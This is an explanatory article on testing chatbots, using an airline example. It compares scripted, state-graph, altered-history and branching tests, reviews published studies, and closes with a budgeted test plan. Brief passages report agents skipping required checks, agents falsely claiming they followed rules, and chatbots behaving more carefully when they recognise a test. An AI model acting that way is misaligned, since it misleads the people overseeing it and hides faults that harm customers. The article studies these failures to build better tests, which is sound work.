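Botium's tests detected flow faults, which are more relevant to consistency, about half as often as structure faults. One of three reasons Clerissi and colleagues give for the missed faults is that Botium checks whether the chatbot has recognised the right intent but can't check the reply precisely. For example, when a user said "Paper", a faulty copy of the rock-paper-scissors chatbot replied "You chose None", and the test passed.

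Botium also missed faults because the conversations it generated were short and rarely followed up on a user's choice. In the food-ordering chatbot, the researchers removed the step that asks for an address after the user chooses home delivery. Botium missed this fault because none of its tests continued past the choice of home delivery. Finally, Botium can't test anything that the developers' example phrases leave out, a limit it also has on Dialogflow.

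The three chatbots are small and have fixed intents, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. But the missing delivery question closely resembles a skipped confirmation. Many short conversations wouldn't help the airline find fault B unless some reached the point where the customer can withdraw.

### When the planted faults suit one method

The choice of planted faults can decide which method finds more. Suppose the airline plants 20 faults by deleting arrows from its cancellation graph. Tests that cover every arrow will probably find nearly all of them, while scripts about refunds and luggage will find few. If the airline instead plants 20 faults that make the chatbot forget what the customer said at turn 1, the scripts will probably find more. Neither result would show which method finds more of the faults that real chatbots have.

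In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) tested ten systems in which several AI agents share the work, for example with one agent sorting requests and another booking seats. Each system has a map of its agents, their tools, the tools they must not use, and the routes for passing a customer from one agent to another. They planted 1,084 faults, each by changing one item on a map, such as deleting a route or removing a restriction. They then compared four sets of tests, running each test three times.

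| Tests | Detected changes in how the agents worked together | Detected forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| One for every item on the map | 100% | 100% |
| Items close to the first agent, like a developer's quick check | 72% | 56% |
| One or two ordinary tasks per agent | 56% | 50% |
| A random tenth of the items | 49% | 40% |

The tests in the top row got a perfect score because the researchers counted only faults that at least one test for the changed item detected, and this set contained all those tests. For changes in how the agents worked together, 983 of the 1,084 planted faults met that condition. Counting all 1,084 would give 91%, although some of the other 101 may not have changed the system's behaviour.

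Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe the full set as an upper limit and don't claim that it is surprisingly effective. The sets also differed in size. For one customer-service system, the full set had 13 tests, the set of ordinary tasks had five, and the random set had about one. Each test was a single request, so the study provides little evidence about contradictions across turns.

Tests of ordinary tasks found only half of the planted faults that let an agent do something the original system prohibited. An agent that has lost a restriction still completes ordinary requests, so a tester has to ask for something it should refuse. The airline's tests therefore need customers who ask for a refund on an old Saver ticket as well as customers who are entitled to a refund.

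A fairer comparison would use faults from real complaints, or faults planted by someone who hasn't seen the tests, and report a separate score for each type of fault. It would also give each method the same resources, including those used to prepare the tests. The airline's three faults wouldn't allow a fair comparison, because a state graph is almost perfectly suited to finding fault B, and a pressure script to finding fault C.

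### Fixed and adaptive conversations

Fixed scripts can also lose their value as models improve. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared existing fixed conversations with adaptive ones on five open models. The adaptive tests used a small language model trained to play the user. It received a higher reward when the tested model came closer to failing, and gradually learned which messages worked.

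One task tested self-consistency with 73 conversations in which the user disputes a correct answer. The other tested memory with 20 conversations in which the user states a preference that the model should respect later. The table shows how often the tested model failed. In the adaptive version, the trained user wrote two messages per conversation.

| Tested model | Self-consistency, fixed | Self-consistency, adaptive | Memory, fixed | Memory, adaptive |
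|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 21% | 36% | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 52% | 40% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 42% | 35% | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 44% | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

Adaptive tests were clearly better at finding self-consistency failures. Four of the models almost never failed the fixed conversations, which were older than the models, but the trained user could still make them back down. A chatbot that passes an old set of fixed conversations may therefore give in to a customer who objects differently.

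The memory results are less favourable to adaptive testing than the paper's summary suggests. Fixed conversations produced more failures in three of the five models, and their average failure rate was 25%, compared with 19% for adaptive ones. The comparison is imprecise because, with only 20 conversations, each failure changes the fixed result by five percentage points. Still, it gives the airline no reason to replace good memory scripts with an adaptive search.

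Adaptive tests need many more queries to the tested model. Training the simulated user took up to a few thousand, while the fixed set for self-consistency had only 73 conversations. The simulated user usually settled on a single way of objecting, so hundreds of failures could all come from one weakness. For self-consistency, it was also trained and tested on the same 73 conversations, though training on just one still produced failures in about 30% of cases on average.

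The self-consistency test looked for phrases such as "I made a mistake", so it could count a model that apologised but kept its answer, as the airline's chatbot may do. An adaptive test for fault C should reward the simulated customer only when the chatbot changes its stated allowance from one bag to two.

### The comparisons that are still missing

*Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, by the MutaBot researchers Clerissi, Masserini, Micucci and Mariani, describes the largest planned comparison of chatbot testing tools. They plan to run Botium, Charm, CTG and two other tools, Asymob and Tracer, on 45 chatbots. Asymob chooses tests to cover as much of the chatbot's design as possible. Tracer exchanges messages with the chatbot to identify what it can do, then uses a language model to simulate suitable customers.

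The planned evaluation will measure how many generated tests work, how much of the conversation and the underlying software they cover, how reliable their verdicts are, and how often a verdict changes when a test is rerun. MutaBot will plant faults, and people will check whether the tests' verdicts are right. Each test will run five times.

The researchers published this design before running the experiments, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The comparison will also have limits. Only Botium works on all three platforms in the study. Charm and CTG work only on Dialogflow and Tracer works only on Rasa, so Tracer won't be tested on the same chatbots as those two. Each tool will run until it finishes, because a shared time limit would leave some test sets incomplete. The researchers will record how long each tool takes, but a tool may find more faults only because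 it ran longer.

The study covers chatbots with fixed intents and excludes those built around a large language model. None of the five tools branches from a saved conversation or compares a chatbot's replies when the conversation history is reordered.

No published experiment seems to have run all four approaches on one chatbot at equal cost. The closest experiments compare fewer approaches. For example, Nakash and colleagues compared full conversations against branching, at 12 conversations per task. The evidence therefore supports using several approaches for different faults but doesn't show how to divide a budget between them.

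### What all four approaches can miss

All four approaches depend on a person or model coming up with the customer. For example, a customer booking for an elderly parent may switch between "I" and "she", and the chatbot may lose track of who is a gold member. A script won't include this customer unless its author thinks of them. Reordering can't add the second person, the state graph has no state for "speaking for someone else", and branches keep the original customer. The best remedy is to read a random sample of real conversations and turn the surprising ones into tests, though the sample still leaves out people who gave up before writing anything.

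Lin and colleagues note that a tester who reads only the conversation can't detect when a tool silently changes the amount of a refund. For example, an airline's chatbot might promise 240 euros while the booking system pays 204. A database check would reveal this, but it can still miss a step that the chatbot skipped.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that skip a required check and reach the right result by luck. For example, the airline's chatbot might cancel a ticket without waiting for the customer to say "yes". If the customer did want to cancel, the final database would be correct, but the same fault could cancel a ticket that another customer wanted to keep. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls tasks completed by breaking the rules "corrupt successes".

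An agent's own report of what it did is little help to a tester. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to follow a long company handbook, found that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. The paper calls this self-report "the least reliable artifact in the trajectory". If the airline's chatbot writes "I've checked your account", a judge that reads only the conversation may believe it. The tester needs an ordered log of every tool call to check whether the chatbot opened the account.

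A checker that reads a log of the agent's actions can find faults that scoring only the outcome would miss, but it needs the right rules. In one airline conversation from *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the agent got full marks for the outcome but didn't look at the booking again after cancelling it. The checking program reported the omission because its predicted plan included that step. The airline would have to decide whether its policy requires the second look. If it doesn't, the report is a false alarm.

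A chatbot might also recognise a test and behave more carefully than it does with customers. Tests often contain clues, such as unusually tidy messages, invented names or the same request many times in a row. All four approaches have this problem because they use artificial conversations. Testers can reduce the clues by using real customers' wording and spelling, with personal details removed. Comparing failure rates in tests and similar real conversations can reveal a difference, but it won't show whether recognising the test caused it.

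### A test plan for two budgets

The plan below divides 300 or 3,000 sessions between the approaches. The shares are a judgement based on the faults each approach can find, because no experiment supports particular numbers. Each branch counts as one session.

| Use | Small budget (300 sessions) | Large budget (3,000 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios | 120 (40%): 6 scripts, 20 runs each | 900 (30%): 90 scripts, 10 runs each |
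| State-graph tests | 75 (25%): 5 endings, 15 runs each | 600 (20%): 300 withdrawals and 300 other sessions |
| Altered histories | 45 (15%): 3 versions, 15 runs each | 450 (15%): 150 conversations in 3 versions |
| Branching | None | 600 (20%): 150 saved conversations, 4 branches each |
| Repeating failures | 60 (20%) | 450 (15%) |

The six scripts in the small budget are the refund question at turn 4, the same question at turn 9, the three baggage sessions, and one simulated customer with an ordinary goal. The state-graph tests are the four endings for fault B and the session with a premature "yes". The altered histories are the three versions of the refund conversation. None of the budget goes to branching because building a reliable way to save and restore the chatbot would probably take more work than it saved.

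Twenty runs of a script have an 88% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 10% of sessions, but only an 18% chance for one that occurs in 1%. The small budget is enough to find common faults but can't show that rare ones are absent. With the large budget, 300 withdrawals without a wrong cancellation would indicate a failure rate below about 1% for that kind of conversation.

Scripts get a smaller share of the large budget because people have to write or check them. Trained editors needed 74 minutes to finish a conversation from a model's draft. At that rate, 90 scripts would take about 111 hours. A program can produce most of the altered histories and branches from those scripts, but someone still has to check that each change leaves the expected answer clear.

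The order of work is the same for both budgets, except that the small one skips branching:

1. Write the requirements and take the correct values from the policy. Connect the tests to the booking database and the log of tool use.
2. Plant one fault for each requirement in a copy of the chatbot, and confirm that the tests and the judge detect it. If the fault occurs every time, a few sessions are enough.
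3. Run the state-graph tests for actions that are hard to undo. One confirmed cancellation without permission is a reason to stop and fix the chatbot.
4. Run the scripts, starting with the promises that could cost customers the most.
5. Alter the histories of scripts that the chatbot passed.
6. Branch from saved conversations, especially those in which the chatbot hedged or recovered from a mistake.
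7. Repeat each new failure together with its comparison conversation before looking for a cause.

After each change to the chatbot, the tester should rerun the permanent scripts and spend the rest of the budget on new conversations. Huang and colleagues' results for self-consistency are a reason not to spend the whole budget on the permanent scripts.

### From a discovered failure to a permanent script

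Suppose random reordering reveals fault A, and the tester doesn't yet know about the six-turn limit. The failed session is a poor permanent test as it stands, because nobody can tell which of its turns matter. The tester can turn it into a better one in five steps:

1. Save the full conversation, the chatbot's version and settings, the database, and the log of tool use.
2. Run the failed version and the version that passed about 20 times each, to check that the difference isn't chance.
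3. Replace or remove one intervening turn at a time and see whether the failure remains.
4. Write the expected answer from the policy. The earlier reply may be wrong too.
5. Confirm that the script fails on the old chatbot and passes on the repaired one, and that the comparison conversation passes on both.

The third step is especially informative for fault A because it shows the developers that the number of turns matters and the subject doesn't. The contradiction remains when they replace the question about the cat's papers with one about meals, but disappears when they remove the question altogether. Removing it moves the refund question to turn 8, when the chatbot's earlier answer is still among the six turns that the model receives.

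The permanent test also needs a longer version. A developer might respond to the failure by giving the model the last eight turns instead of the last six. The original script would then pass, because at turn 9 the model would receive turns 1 to 8, including the booking record and the earlier answer. But at turn 11 it would receive only turns 3 to 10, and the chatbot would again tell a customer with a refundable ticket that they would get nothing back.
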